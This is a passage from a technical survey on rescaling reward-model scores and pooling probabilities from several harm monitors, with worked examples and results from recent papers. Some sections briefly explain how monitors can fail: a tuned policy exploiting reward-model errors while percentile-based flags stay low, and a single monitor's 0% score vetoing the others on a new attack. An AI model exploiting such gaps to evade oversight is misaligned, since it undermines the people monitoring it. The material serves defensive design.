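With raw rewards, the uneven reply's very high harmlessness score exactly offsets its poor helpfulness score. The transformed sum favours the balanced reply by a factor of 1.8.

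The transform also limits the benefit of very high rewards. Raising the probability of beating the reference answer from 99% to 99.9% multiplies a reply's weight by 10 with the raw reward, but by only 1.01 with the transformed reward. A reward model probably can't distinguish two such replies reliably, so the raw reward gives a lot of weight to noise.

Wang and colleagues tested the sum of transformed rewards by tuning a small PaLM 2 model for helpfulness and harmlessness together. They counted a reply as a win if a larger reward model, not used in tuning, scored it above the untuned model's median on both criteria. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum of raw rewards. It also did better when they picked the best of up to 191 sampled replies instead of tuning the model, which rules out an accident of the training algorithm. In separate tests with one criterion at a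 time, tuning on the raw reward led the model to format answers as lists and to tell users to consult a professional, and the transform made both less common. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ones used in tuning, so it may share some of their errors.

The transform needs the baseline. Without it, applying the log-sigmoid to the rewards gave worse results than leaving them untransformed, because the rewards' arbitrary offset determined where the curve flattened for each prompt.

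Multiplying probabilities assumes that the criteria are independent, and this assumption matters more with more criteria. If a reply has a 90% chance of meeting each of two criteria, the true chance of meeting both is between 80% and 90%, so the product, 81%, is at most one percentage point too high. With ten such criteria, the product is 35%, but the true chance could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. The product is also wrong when two reward models measure the same thing. If two copies of one harmlessness model each give 90%, the product is 81%, but the probability should stay at 90% because the second copy adds no information.

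### Percentiles and win rates

Converting rewards to percentiles removes both their offset and their scale, because a percentile depends only on the order of the scores. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces a reply's reward with the share of the reference policy's replies to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. If ties are rare, the percentiles of the reference policy's replies are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt and every reward model.

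Balashankar and colleagues call this step calibration, but the resulting percentile is how often the reward model scores a reply above reference replies, not a calibrated probability of anything a person would judge.

One experiment tested how far raw rewards are from percentiles. A reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness scored 100 replies to each of 10 random prompts, and each reply's score was plotted against its rank. For most prompts, the points lay far from the diagonal where score and rank match, and the size of the gap varied between prompts. This is unsurprising because Bradley-Terry training isn't designed to make rewards match percentile ranks. These results show that the same reward can indicate an excellent reply to one prompt and a mediocre reply to another, but ten prompts are too few to estimate how common large gaps are.

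The percentile has to be estimated from a sample. With K reference replies, the estimates for all possible replies to a prompt are within √(ln(2/δ)/(2K)) of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 replies and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.14. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 18,000 replies per prompt.

Once every reward is on the same scale, a developer can choose which part of the scale to emphasise. An attacker may ask a chatbot the same harmful question many times and keep the worst reply, so Balashankar and colleagues trained on −exp(−10u), where u is the reply's percentile, to give the most weight to improving the worst replies. They then compared the worst of several replies from the tuned model with the worst from the untuned one. The tuned model's win rate was up to 5% higher than with the best competing method. A larger model judged the replies and matched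 human choices on harmlessness 77% of the time.

### Several rewards at once

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, applied win rates to three reward models for generated images. One scored overall human preference, one scored how well the image matched its prompt, and one scored aesthetics. Two of the three had not learned from pairwise choices at all, so their raw scores had no common unit. The method, CaPO, generates 16 images for each prompt and gives image i the reward

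R(i) = average over the other images j of σ(r(i) − r(j)).

This is the image's expected win rate against the others, if the Bradley-Terry model holds. Lee and colleagues then tried two ways of choosing better and worse images to train on. The first adds the three win rates and takes the images with the highest and lowest totals. The second uses Pareto frontiers. An image dominates another if its win rate is at least as high on all three rewards. The method draws the better image from those that no other image dominates, and the worse one from those that dominate no other image. Lee and colleagues also merged three models, each tuned separately on one reward. The table shows average scores for the image generator SDXL.

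| Training method | Overall preference | Match to prompt | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.953 |
| Sum of win rates | 11.62 | 0.834 | 6.258 |
| Merged models | 11.44 | 0.835 | 6.259 |
| Pareto frontiers | 11.66 | 0.839 | 6.340 |

The frontier method was best on all three scores here, but merging gave the highest overall preference score on a second image generator. The sum also did well, which suggests that simple addition is reasonable once the rewards are converted to win rates. The experiment doesn't show how much the conversion contributed, because even the sum used win rates instead of raw rewards.

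Combining rewards matters because tuning a model on one reward can lower its scores on others. When Lee and colleagues used DPO to tune SDXL for aesthetics alone, its images beat the untuned model's 82% of the time on aesthetics but only 46% of the time on matching the prompt. With CaPO instead of DPO, the figures were 83% and 50%.

### A percentile reward with an exact Z

Percentiles also make Z(x) easy to calculate. The sum over replies is an average over the reference policy,

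Z(x) = E[exp(r(x, y)/β)], with y drawn from π_ref,

so it depends only on how the rewards of reference replies are distributed. For rewards that follow a standard normal distribution, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* calculates that a usable sampling estimate at β = 0.1 would need about 10⁴⁰ replies. If the reward is the percentile t, which is uniform between 0 and 1, the average is a simple integral:

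Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β·(exp(1/β) − 1).

The normalizing constant is the same for every prompt, and at β = 0.1 it is about 2,203. Dividing exp(t/β) by this constant gives the factor by which tuning multiplies a reply's probability.

| Percentile of the reply | Tuned probability divided by reference probability |
|---|---|
| 100th | 10.0 |
| 90th | 3.7 |
| 77th | 1.0 |
| 50th | 0.07 |
| 10th | 0.001 |

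Each reply now has its own target, so training no longer needs pairs. The method (QRPO) samples reference replies in advance, uses them to estimate the percentile of each training reply, and fits log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] to its target by least squares. The percentile estimate still has sampling error, but much less than an estimate of Z(x) would have.

Some of the best results used only one reference reply per prompt. The estimated percentile is then either 0 or 1, depending on which reply scores higher. This estimate is very noisy for any one prompt but correct on average, and least squares can average out the noise over many prompts. More reference replies helped when the training replies came from the policy itself. They made little difference when the training replies came from a stronger model, because most of those scored above nearly all the reference replies.

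The researchers trained 225 models with each method and selected the best on separate validation data. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model. SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts for length, and REBEL fits the difference between two rewards.

| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air data | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback data | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air data | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback data |
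|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

QRPO was clearly ahead only on Llama with UltraFeedback. Without the length correction, DPO beat QRPO on Mistral with both datasets. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests the code passes, QRPO reached an average pass rate of 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 20.9% before tuning. QRPO's lead over DPO there is about twice the larger of their reported error margins.

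### Offsets between the models that wrote the replies

Converting rewards separately for each prompt doesn't correct a reward model that overrates a particular language model's replies. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared five reward models with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the replies of two anonymous language models. Average rewards rose with Arena ratings, but some language models scored far higher than their ratings justified. These overrated models had all been through preference tuning, so they may have learned a style that reward models score more highly than people do.

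CHARM corrects this with one number per overrated model:

1. Choose an overrated model O and a reference model R, and collect replies from both to the same prompts.
2. Convert their Arena ratings into an expected win rate for O, 1/(1 + 10^((rating of R − rating of O)/400)).
3. Find the offset Δ for which the average of σ(r_O + Δ − r_R) equals that win rate.
4. Add Δ to all of O's rewards, decide again which reply in each pair is better, and fine-tune the reward model on the new pairs.

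If O's Elo rating is 100 points higher than R's, O should win 64% of votes against R, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.58. Suppose O's rewards are always 2.2 higher than R's, which implies a 90% win rate. Then Δ, the correction added to the gap, is 0.58 − 2.2, or about −1.6.

Zhu and colleagues applied this to 20,000 prompts. The reward model with the largest mismatch improved from 68.7% to 73.9% on the chat part of RM-Bench, a test of picking the better of two replies. Fine-tuning it on the same pairs without the offset raised its score only to 68.9%, so the gain came from the correction rather than extra training. The reward model with the smallest mismatch fell from 66.3% to 66.0% on the whole benchmark, which is consistent with the method helping only when there is a bias to correct. Scores on the safety part barely changed for any of the five reward models.

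A single offset Δ is accurate only if the reward model overrates O by about the same amount on every kind of task. If the model overrates O's essays but not its code, Δ will be too small for the essays and will make the code's scores too low.

### Learning an absolute scale

Another solution is to train on ratings of single replies, which leave no offset free. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, collected 186,000 replies from real conversations with chatbots and had a language model classify the user's next message into one of four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). Their reward model, WildReward, estimates the probability that a reply exceeds each level, and its score is

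R = 1 + P(level above 1) + P(level above 2) + P(level above 3).

This is the expected level, so a score of 3 is meant to indicate the same satisfaction on every prompt.

To test this, Peng and colleagues took 948 replies to different prompts and measured how often a reply that satisfied its user outscored one that didn't. WildReward did significantly better than conventional reward models trained on pairs, as we would expect given the free offset. However, the comparison favours WildReward because the test labels came from the same collection of conversations and labelling process as its training data.

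They also used Platt scaling to convert the margin between the scores of two replies to one prompt into a probability, fitting it on half of a benchmark and testing it on the other half. The calibration error was 2.8% for WildReward and 8.8% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. Keeping only the pairs with a margin above 0.2 left about half of them and raised accuracy to 87%. An operator could send the other pairs to a stronger model or a person. These probabilities concern which of two replies is better, so they don't apply to a single reply on its own.

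### What a percentile leaves out

A percentile discards how much better one reply is than another. Suppose two reward models each score three replies to the same prompt:

| Reply | Model A: reward | Model B: reward | Percentile rank in both | Model A: CaPO win rate | Model B: CaPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.2 | 6 | Highest | 54% | 98% |
| Middle | 0.1 | 3 | Middle | 50% | 50% |
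| Worst | 0 | 0 | Lowest | 46% | 2% |

Model A gives the two replies almost the same score and model B gives them very different scores, but the percentiles are identical for both models. Averaging percentiles would therefore give model A's small difference as much influence as model B's large one. CaPO's win rates preserve the size of the difference, but using them requires trusting each model's scale. Percentiles are safer when the scales are unreliable, or when a model's scores were never meant as Bradley-Terry rewards.

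For safety monitoring, the bigger problem is that a percentile ranks a reply only against other replies to the same prompt. If the reference policy complies with 95% of requests for working malware, a reply at the 90th percentile may well contain malware, while a reply at the 1st percentile for a poem request is probably a bad poem. Comparing each reply with a fixed refusal, as Wang and colleagues do for harmlessness, handles the malware case better because the standard does not depend on how the reference policy behaves.

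### Preference is not correctness or safety

All these scales inherit the judgements behind the reward model. Chatbot Arena votes reflect what people like, and people can like a confident wrong answer. The problem is clearer in WildReward's data, where users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the dataset. When they trained the smaller version of WildReward without this correction, its accuracy at scoring refusals above harmful answers fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy at scoring helpful answers higher on harmless prompts rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, because it had learned to give refusals lower scores in general.

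Correcting the labels helped a great deal here, but only after someone noticed the problem. Converting scores to percentiles or win rates could not have revealed it, because both preserve the reward model's ranking. More objective rewards, such as the share of tests a program passes, don't depend on human taste but exist for only some tasks.

### When the tuned policy moves

A percentile describes a reply's position among the reference policy's replies, but tuning changes which replies are typical. Under the ideal QRPO policy with β = 0.1, 63% of replies would fall in the top tenth of the reference distribution, and a monitor that flagged the bottom 1% of reference replies would flag about one reply in 200,000. That low rate is right if the policy has really improved, but if it has learned to exploit errors in the reward model, the monitor will flag few replies even as they get worse.

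Developers can sample new reference replies as training proceeds. The Llama 3 models, for example, went through several rounds of DPO, each with fresh samples and a new reference policy. Fresh samples also helped training in experiments by Peng and colleagues, where DPO on replies sampled in advance raised Llama 3.1 8B's average benchmark score only from 58.1 to 58.6, while sampling replies during training raised it to 62.6. But fresh samples don't always justify the extra computation. InfAlign's percentiles, computed once before training, did about as well as GRPO, which compares each reply with others sampled during training.

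New reference replies make the percentiles evenly spread again, but they don't show whether people still agree with the reward model's ranking. Checking that requires new human judgements of the tuned policy's replies, especially the highest-reward ones, where the policy is most likely to have exploited the reward model's errors.

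## Rules for pooling probabilities

A pooling rule is a fixed formula that merges several probabilities into one. An operator can apply it without labelled examples of how the models behave together, but each formula is based on an assumption about how the models' evidence overlaps, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

In the opening example, the probe, the guard model and the reward model gave an exchange probabilities of harm of 2.0%, 4.8% and 0.3%, at a base rate of 0.1%. Their likelihood ratios were 20, 50 and 3. Four common rules give these results:

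| Rule | Calculation | Pooled probability | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | (1.96% + 4.77% + 0.30%) / 3 | 2.3% | One of the models is right, and each is equally likely to be the one |
| Average of log-odds | Odds of (20 × 50 × 3)^(1/3) to 999 | 1.4% | The models measure the same evidence with different errors |
| Noisy-OR | 1 − 0.9804 × 0.9523 × 0.9970 | 6.9% | Each model detects its own kind of harm, and the kinds occur independently |
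| Product of likelihood ratios | Odds of 20 × 50 × 3 to 999 | 75% | Each model adds new evidence about the same harm |

Both averages stay between the lowest and the highest input, so they can't combine three weak signals into a strong one, whereas multiplying the likelihood ratios can. If the three scores are independent among harmful exchanges, and also among harmless ones, Bayes' rule gives 75% and the averages are far too low.

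If the scores are not independent, the product of likelihood ratios can be far too high. Suppose the operator runs the guard model three times and gets 4.8% each time. Both averages remain at 4.8%, which is correct because the second and third runs added no information. The product rises to 99.2%, and noisy-OR rises to 13.6%.

The product must count the base rate only once. Each model's probability already includes it, so multiplying the three models' odds would count it three times and give a probability of about 0.0003%. With K models, the correct formula is

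pooled odds = (product of the models' odds) / (prior odds)^(K − 1).

The average of log-odds and the product of likelihood ratios belong to one family:

pooled log-odds = log prior odds + Σ wₖ·log LRₖ.

With three models, weights of 1/3 give the 1.4%, weights of 2/3 give 17%, and weights of 1 give the 75%. The right weights depend on how much evidence the models share, and the three probabilities alone are not enough to determine that.

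### Linear and logarithmic pools

A linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities, Σ wₖpₖ, with weights that add up to 1. It is also called a mixture. A logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities after raising each to the power of its weight, then divides by a normalising constant:

P(y) = Π Pₖ(y)^wₖ / Z.

For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as averaging the log-odds. Machine-learning papers often call the result a product of experts, after a 2002 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, although that name also covers products in which every exponent is 1.

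*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes mixtures as a logical OR and products as a logical AND. A mixture (linear pool) keeps every outcome that any model considers likely, while a product (logarithmic pool) concentrates on outcomes they all consider reasonably likely. With equal weights, the linear pool is the distribution q that minimises the average of KL(Pₖ‖q), the KL divergence from each model's distribution Pₖ to q, and the logarithmic pool minimises the average of KL(q‖Pₖ). The first average is infinite if q rules out an outcome that any model considers possible, and the second is infinite if q allows an outcome that any model rules out.

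The table shows how these and the other rules behave. The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest of the models' probabilities of harm.

| Rule | Effect of one model giving 0% | Effect of adding a copy of every model | Can the operator apply shared evidence before or after pooling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Lowers the result by that model's share | None | No, the results differ |
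| Logarithmic pool | Forces the result to 0% | None | Yes |
| Minimum | Forces the result to 0% | None | Yes |
| Maximum | None, unless all give 0% | None | Yes |
| Noisy-OR | None | Raises the result | No, the results differ |
| Product of likelihood ratios | Forces the result to 0% | Counts the evidence twice | Yes, if counted once |

### How one model can veto the rest

If one model gives a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool is zero, whatever the other models give. A very small probability has nearly the same effect. If two monitors give a 90% probability of harm and a third gives 0.0001%, the linear pool is 60% but the logarithmic pool is 4.1%.

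A veto makes sense when an outcome must pass every model's test, such as a reply that must be both helpful and harmless. It is dangerous for detecting harm, because one monitor that wrongly gives 0% for a new kind of attack could clear exchanges that every other monitor flags. Isotonic regression makes such failures more likely, because its lowest step is often exactly zero. A probability of 100% from any one model forces the pool to 100%. If one model gives 0% and another 100%, the logarithmic pool is undefined.

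Capping the inputs reduces the effect of an extreme score. If the operator sets a floor of 1% on every probability, the pool in this example rises from 4.1% to 48%. But a 1% floor would make no sense at a base rate of 0.1%, so in ordinary traffic it is better to cap the likelihood ratios.

Noisy-OR and the maximum also allow a veto, but by high scores rather than low ones. If one monitor wrongly gives 100%, the pooled probability is 100% whatever the others give. A monitor that misses an attack can't lower the result below another monitor's score.

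### Which rules respect Bayesian updating

Suppose the operator learns that the account in the opening example is already under investigation, and that this multiplies the odds of harm by ten. The operator could update each model's probability and then pool the results, or pool the probabilities first and update once. A pooling rule is called externally Bayesian if both orders give the same result.

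The linear pool fails this test. Updating first gives 16.7%, 33.4% and 2.9%, which average 17.7%. Pooling first gives 2.3%, which the new evidence raises to 19.3%. The logarithmic pool gives 12.6% either way, because multiplying each model's odds by 10 multiplies the pooled odds by 10 to the power of the sum of the weights, which is 1.

This property is useful when the base rate changes, because a base-rate correction is a shared update. An operator using a logarithmic pool gets the same answer whether they correct the inputs or the output. With a linear pool, the two methods give different answers, and the rule provides no basis for choosing between them.

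The linear pool has a different advantage when operators merge categories. Suppose two guard models divide their probability among fraud, weapons and harmless content:

| | Fraud | Weapons | Harmless | Harm in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guard | 40% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Second guard | 10% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Linear pool | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Logarithmic pool | 22% | 22% | 56% | 44% |

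Both guards give a 50% probability of harm, and so does the linear pool. The logarithmic pool gives 44%, because it lowers the probability of categories on which the guards differ, and they give different probabilities for fraud and for weapons. If the operator had merged fraud and weapons into "harm" before pooling, the logarithmic pool would also have given 50%. An operator who uses a logarithmic pool should therefore pool over the categories on which a decision depends.

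### Generalised means

Linear and logarithmic pools are two points on a continuous scale. The generalised mean of order r is

M_r(y) = [(1/K)·Σ Pₖ(y)^r]^(1/r),

and dividing by its sum over all outcomes turns it into a probability distribution. An order of 1 gives the linear pool, and the limit as r approaches 0 gives the logarithmic pool. The formula approaches the minimum as r falls towards −∞ and the maximum as r rises towards +∞. In the opening example the pooled probability of harm rises with r:

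| Order r | −∞ | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 4.6% |

The last value is 4.6% rather than 4.8% because the highest probabilities of harm and of no harm add up to more than 1, so normalising lowers both.

Razafindralambo and colleagues proved that for any r from 0 to 1, the pool's log-likelihood is at least as high as the average of the models' log-likelihoods. This holds for every case and whichever outcome turns out to be true. The proof has three steps:

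1. Because the logarithm is concave, log M_r(y) is at least the average of log Pₖ(y). (At r = 0 the two are equal.)
2. A generalised mean never falls as r rises, so for r up to 1 it is no larger than the ordinary average. The ordinary average adds up to 1 over all outcomes, so the normalising constant is at most 1.
3. Dividing by a number no larger than 1 cannot lower the result.

Either pool's log loss is guaranteed to be no higher than the models' average, but it can be higher than the best model's. If the exchange in the opening example is harmful, the three models' average log loss is 4.26. The linear pool's loss is 3.75 and the logarithmic pool's is 4.25, both higher than the guard model's 3.04.

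The guarantee fails in two ways for orders outside the range from 0 to 1. With negative orders, it fails where the models disagree. In a counterexample by Razafindralambo and colleagues, two classifiers give the true label 90% and 1%. The minimum rule takes the lower probability for each label, which is 1% for the true label and 10% for the other. After normalising, the true label gets 9.1%, which is below 9.5%, the probability whose logarithm equals the models' average log-likelihood.

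Pooling with a power mean of order above 1 can lower a label's probability even when the models agree on it. For example, two classifiers both give the true label 90%, but one gives the other two labels 3% and 7%, while the other gives them 7% and 3%. The maximum rule, which is the power mean of infinite order, takes 90%, 7% and 7%. These add up to 104%, so normalising lowers the true label to 86.5%, which is less than either model gave it.

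The researchers then tested the orders on three datasets. For each dataset, they trained ensembles of ten neural networks that differed only in their random starting values and the sequence of the training data, and repeated this five times.

| Dataset | Task | Best order |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Classify photographs into 100 classes | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| DermaMNIST | Classify skin lesions, with very unequal classes | 0.3 to 0.5 |
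| IMDb | Classify film reviews as positive or negative | 0.6 to 1 |

Every order from 0 to 1 beat the individual models on all three datasets, and the minimum did worse than they did. The CIFAR-100 result shows that the best order can fall outside the range with a guarantee. Neither the linear nor the logarithmic pool was consistently better than the other.

These networks were trained on the same data, and their outputs were already in the same units. A probe, a guard model and a reward model differ much more, so a different order could be best for them. The theorem still applies to their probabilities because it does not depend on how the models relate to one another.

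### Why a product of energy models needs a new constant

For energy models, multiplying probabilities means adding energies. If each energy already includes its β, the product of two models is

P(y) = exp(−E₁(y) − E₂(y)) / Z₁₂.

The new constant Z₁₂ is not the product of the old ones. Suppose one model gives three outputs energies of 1, 2 and 4, and another gives them 4, 2 and 1.

| | First output | Second output | Third output | Normalising constant |
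|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 71% | 26% | 4% | 0.5215 |
| Second model | 4% | 26% | 71% | 0.5215 |
| Linear pool | 37% | 26% | 37% | None needed |
| Product | 21% | 58% | 21% | 0.0318 |

The product of the two old constants is 0.272. The new constant is 0.117 times that product, and 0.117 is also the probability that one random draw from each model would give the same output. The operator can't calculate this probability from the two old constants, because it depends on how much probability both models give to the same outputs.

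The product also favours the second output, which was neither model's first choice. Razafindralambo and colleagues, citing a 1986 review of pooling rules by Christian Genest and James Zidek, note that products tend to be more concentrated than mixtures and often have fewer separate peaks.

The operator can easily sample from a linear pool by picking one model at random, in proportion to its weight, and drawing an output from it. For a product of two models, the operator could draw an output from each and keep only those that match, but this quickly becomes impractical as outputs get longer. If the models matched with a probability of 0.117 at each of 40 independent tokens, the whole texts would match about once in 10³⁷ attempts. The operator therefore needs another method, such as a Markov chain that uses the summed energies. The chain can miss modes of the product even if it found every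 mode of each model when run on them separately.

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, have a further problem. Multiplying two such models at every noise level generally does not give the noisy versions of their product. For example, the product of two normal distributions with variance 1 is a normal distribution with variance 1/2, and adding noise with variance 1 raises that to 3/2. If the noise is added first, each distribution has variance 2 and their product has variance 1. Du and colleagues used Markov chain sampling to compose energy-based diffusion models in a 2023 paper, *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*.

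None of this affects an operator who only wants the probability of harm, because the new constant is then a sum of two terms.

### Averaging can destroy calibration

The average of calibrated monitors can be uncalibrated. In a small counterexample from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, two models each score a case as 0.25 or 0.75, and the four possible pairs of scores are equally common.

| First score | Second score | Average | True frequency of the event |
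|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 100% |

Each model is perfectly calibrated, but their average is not. When the first model gives 0.25, the second gives 0.25 half the time and 0.75 the other half. The event happens in 0% of the former cases and 50% of the latter, which is 25% overall. The same calculation gives 75% for a score of 0.75, and both results also hold for the second model. However, the event never happens when the average is 0.25 and always happens when it is 0.75.

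The average is too cautious because two low scores are stronger evidence than one, but averaging treats them as equally strong. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2010 that any average of distinct calibrated forecasts is always uncalibrated and underconfident. To see why, let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, let pₖ be the calibrated probabilities, and let p̄ be their weighted average.

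1. Because each pₖ is calibrated, the mean of Y·pₖ equals the mean of pₖ². The mean of Y·p̄ is therefore the weighted average of the means of pₖ².
2. For any case, Σ wₖpₖ² = p̄² + Σ wₖ(pₖ − p̄)². The last term measures how much the models disagree.
3. So the mean of Y·p̄ equals the mean of p̄² plus D, where D is the average disagreement.
4. If p̄ were calibrated, the mean of Y·p̄ would equal the mean of p̄², and D would have to be zero. That happens only if the models always agree.

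The same equation implies that a straight line fitted to the outcomes as a function of p̄ has a slope of 1 + D/Var(p̄), where Var(p̄) is the variance of the average. This slope is above 1, so the true frequency tends to be further from the base rate than p̄ is. In the example, D and Var(p̄) are both 0.03125, so the slope is 2.

"Underconfident" here means too close to the base rate, not too close to 50%. In the opening example the base rate is 0.1%, so an average of 2.3% from three calibrated monitors is probably too low. This is an overall trend, and the average could still be too high for some combinations of scores.

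Real monitors are often overconfident. Averaging makes their probabilities less extreme, which may improve calibration, so the theorem doesn't imply that averaging uncalibrated monitors is harmful.

### Recalibrating after pooling

The usual remedy is to fit a calibration map to the pooled probability. In the two-model example, a map that turns 0.25 into 0, leaves 0.50 unchanged and turns 0.75 into 1 restores perfect calibration.

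Ranjan and Gneiting proposed the beta-transformed linear pool, which applies the cumulative distribution function B of a beta distribution to the average:

p = B_{α,β}(Σ wₖpₖ).

Setting α = β = 1 gives the plain average. With α = β = 2, the function is 3x² − 2x³, which moves 0.25 to 0.16 and 0.75 to 0.84. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains how an operator can estimate α, β and the weights together by maximum likelihood. The inputs do not need to be calibrated beforehand.

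For rare events, α and β usually have to differ. If they are equal and above 1, the transform pushes probabilities away from 50%. With α = β = 2, the average of 2.3% in the opening example would fall to 0.16%, although it should probably rise. If they are equal and below 1, the transform pulls probabilities towards 50%. With α = β = 0.5, the 2.3% would rise to about 10%, but an average equal to the base rate of 0.1% would also rise, to 2%. Fitting α and β separately on cases with a realistic base rate avoids both problems.

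Gneiting and Ranjan extended the method from yes-or-no events to forecasts of quantities in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011). They proved that the transform is flexible enough to correct a pool whose forecasts are too wide or too narrow. The theorem is about spread, and a forecast with the right spread can still be wrong in other ways, so the theorem does not establish the conclusion drawn from it in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) that the combined forecast will be calibrated. That paper also notes that the plain linear pool is still more widely used.

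Recalibrating an average can't recover the information that averaging discarded, because every case with the same average gets the same probability. Three monitors at 2.3% each have the same average as the three in the opening example. But if the monitors' evidence is independent, the correct probability is 93% for the three at 2.3% and 75% for the three in the opening example. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that an average of calibrated scores is calibrated only if the true probability depends on the scores through their average alone.

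Recalibration also needs enough labels. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado averaged a logistic regression and a random forest predicting credit risk on the GermanCredit dataset, then fitted a non-decreasing map on separate calibration data. The map worsened the average's log loss on test cases from 0.52 to 0.75. It worsened the random forest's log loss from 0.52 to 0.63 but improved the logistic regression's from 0.73 to 0.55. The average's Brier score barely changed, from 0.17 to 0.18, so a few confident mistakes probably caused most of the increase in its log loss. A map with only two or three parameters would have been less likely to fit noise.

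### Thirteen rules for one model's scores

The most direct comparison of pooling rules for safety classification concerns a single model asked the same question in different words. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) gave 15 wordings of a safety question to each of seven models that read both images and text. They used two benchmarks, UnsafeBench (images) and HoliSafe-Bench (images paired with user requests), for a total of 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

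The wording strongly affected the probabilities. For a given input, the standard deviation of the 15 probabilities averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. The models were also overconfident, with average confidence exceeding accuracy by 18 to 34 percentage points for a typical wording.

Weng and colleagues then pooled the 15 probabilities using each of 13 rules that need no labels and compared the resulting log losses. The table shows five of the rules.

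| Rule | Combinations won, of 14 | Average rank, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 12 | 1.9 |
| Mean weighted towards confident scores | 0 | 2.4 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest score | 1 | 3.1 |
| Mean log-odds | 1 | 9.8 |
| Median probability | 0 | 11.1 |

The mean probability had a lower log loss than the best single wording in 13 of the 14 combinations. Theory guarantees only that its log loss is no higher than the average across the wordings. Mean log-odds probably did badly because a single extreme score can dominate it, and an overconfident model's extreme scores are often wrong.

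These results don't show which rule suits a probe, a guard model and a reward model. One model's answers to fifteen wordings reflect the same training and most of the same blind spots, so they are close to the case of several noisy copies. None of the 13 rules multiplied likelihood ratios. Doing so would have made little sense here, but it might be the best choice for monitors with separate evidence.

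The mean was better than its inputs but did not always beat a constant probability of 40.3%, the share of unsafe training images. It had a lower log loss than that constant for six of the seven models on UnsafeBench, but for only two on HoliSafe-Bench. The mean still ranked cases, which a constant cannot do.

Recalibration helped more in this study than on GermanCredit. Weng and colleagues fitted every map on 8,109 labelled UnsafeBench training images and used cross-validation to choose between temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and no change. They also tried choosing the best combination of one wording and one map. The table gives averages over the seven models.

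| Method | Log loss, UnsafeBench | Calibration error, UnsafeBench | Log loss, HoliSafe-Bench | Calibration error, HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.624 | 10.9% | 0.743 | 16.3% |
| Mean probability, then calibration | 0.566 | 4.9% | 0.651 | 9.7% |
| One wording, then calibration | 0.546 | 4.2% | 0.680 | 13.3% |

When labels came from the same source as the test cases, one well-chosen wording did slightly better than pooling and needed only one query instead of 15. Pooling did better on the unfamiliar benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench, but its better probabilities did not make the threshold transferable. A threshold chosen to limit false alarms to 5% on UnsafeBench training data produced a false alarm rate on HoliSafe-Bench of 17.4% with the calibrated mean and 19.5% with the single wording.

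### Adjusting judges before averaging

Operators can also adjust each model before pooling. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, did this for panels of 11 to 20 small language models that grade texts. Their "calibration" doesn't fit probabilities to labelled outcomes. It reduces the effect of superficial features such as length and formatting, in three steps:

1. Rewrite a sample of texts so that a superficial feature changes but the quality should not.
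2. Have every judge score both versions, and find the patterns of change across the panel that the rewrites produce.
3. Reduce those patterns in the judges' scores for all texts, most strongly where the rewrites had the largest effect.

The table shows the average error of a plain mean of the judges' scores before and after this adjustment, on each dataset's own scale.

| Dataset | Before | After |
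|---|---|---|
| Review-5K | 2.483 | 1.797 |
| ASSET | 33.70 | 31.87 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.981 | 1.039 |
| Yelp | 1.089 | 1.605 |

On two further datasets, tuning on validation data led to no adjustment, so the errors stayed the same. On six tasks with yes-or-no or pairwise answers, the effect on the accuracy of a plain mean was small, ranging from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 1.9.

The strength of the adjustment had been tuned for Shin and Sala's full method, which also learns a weight for each judge, and this puts the plain mean at a disadvantage. On Yelp the full method reached an error of 0.508, less than half that of the unadjusted mean, so the adjusted scores helped when pooled with learned weights but hurt when pooled with a plain mean. One possible reason is that removing a pattern shared by most judges also shifts the overall level of their scores, and only learned weights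 can compensate for that shift. An operator should test an adjustment together with the pooling rule that will use it.

### Noisy-OR in phishing detection

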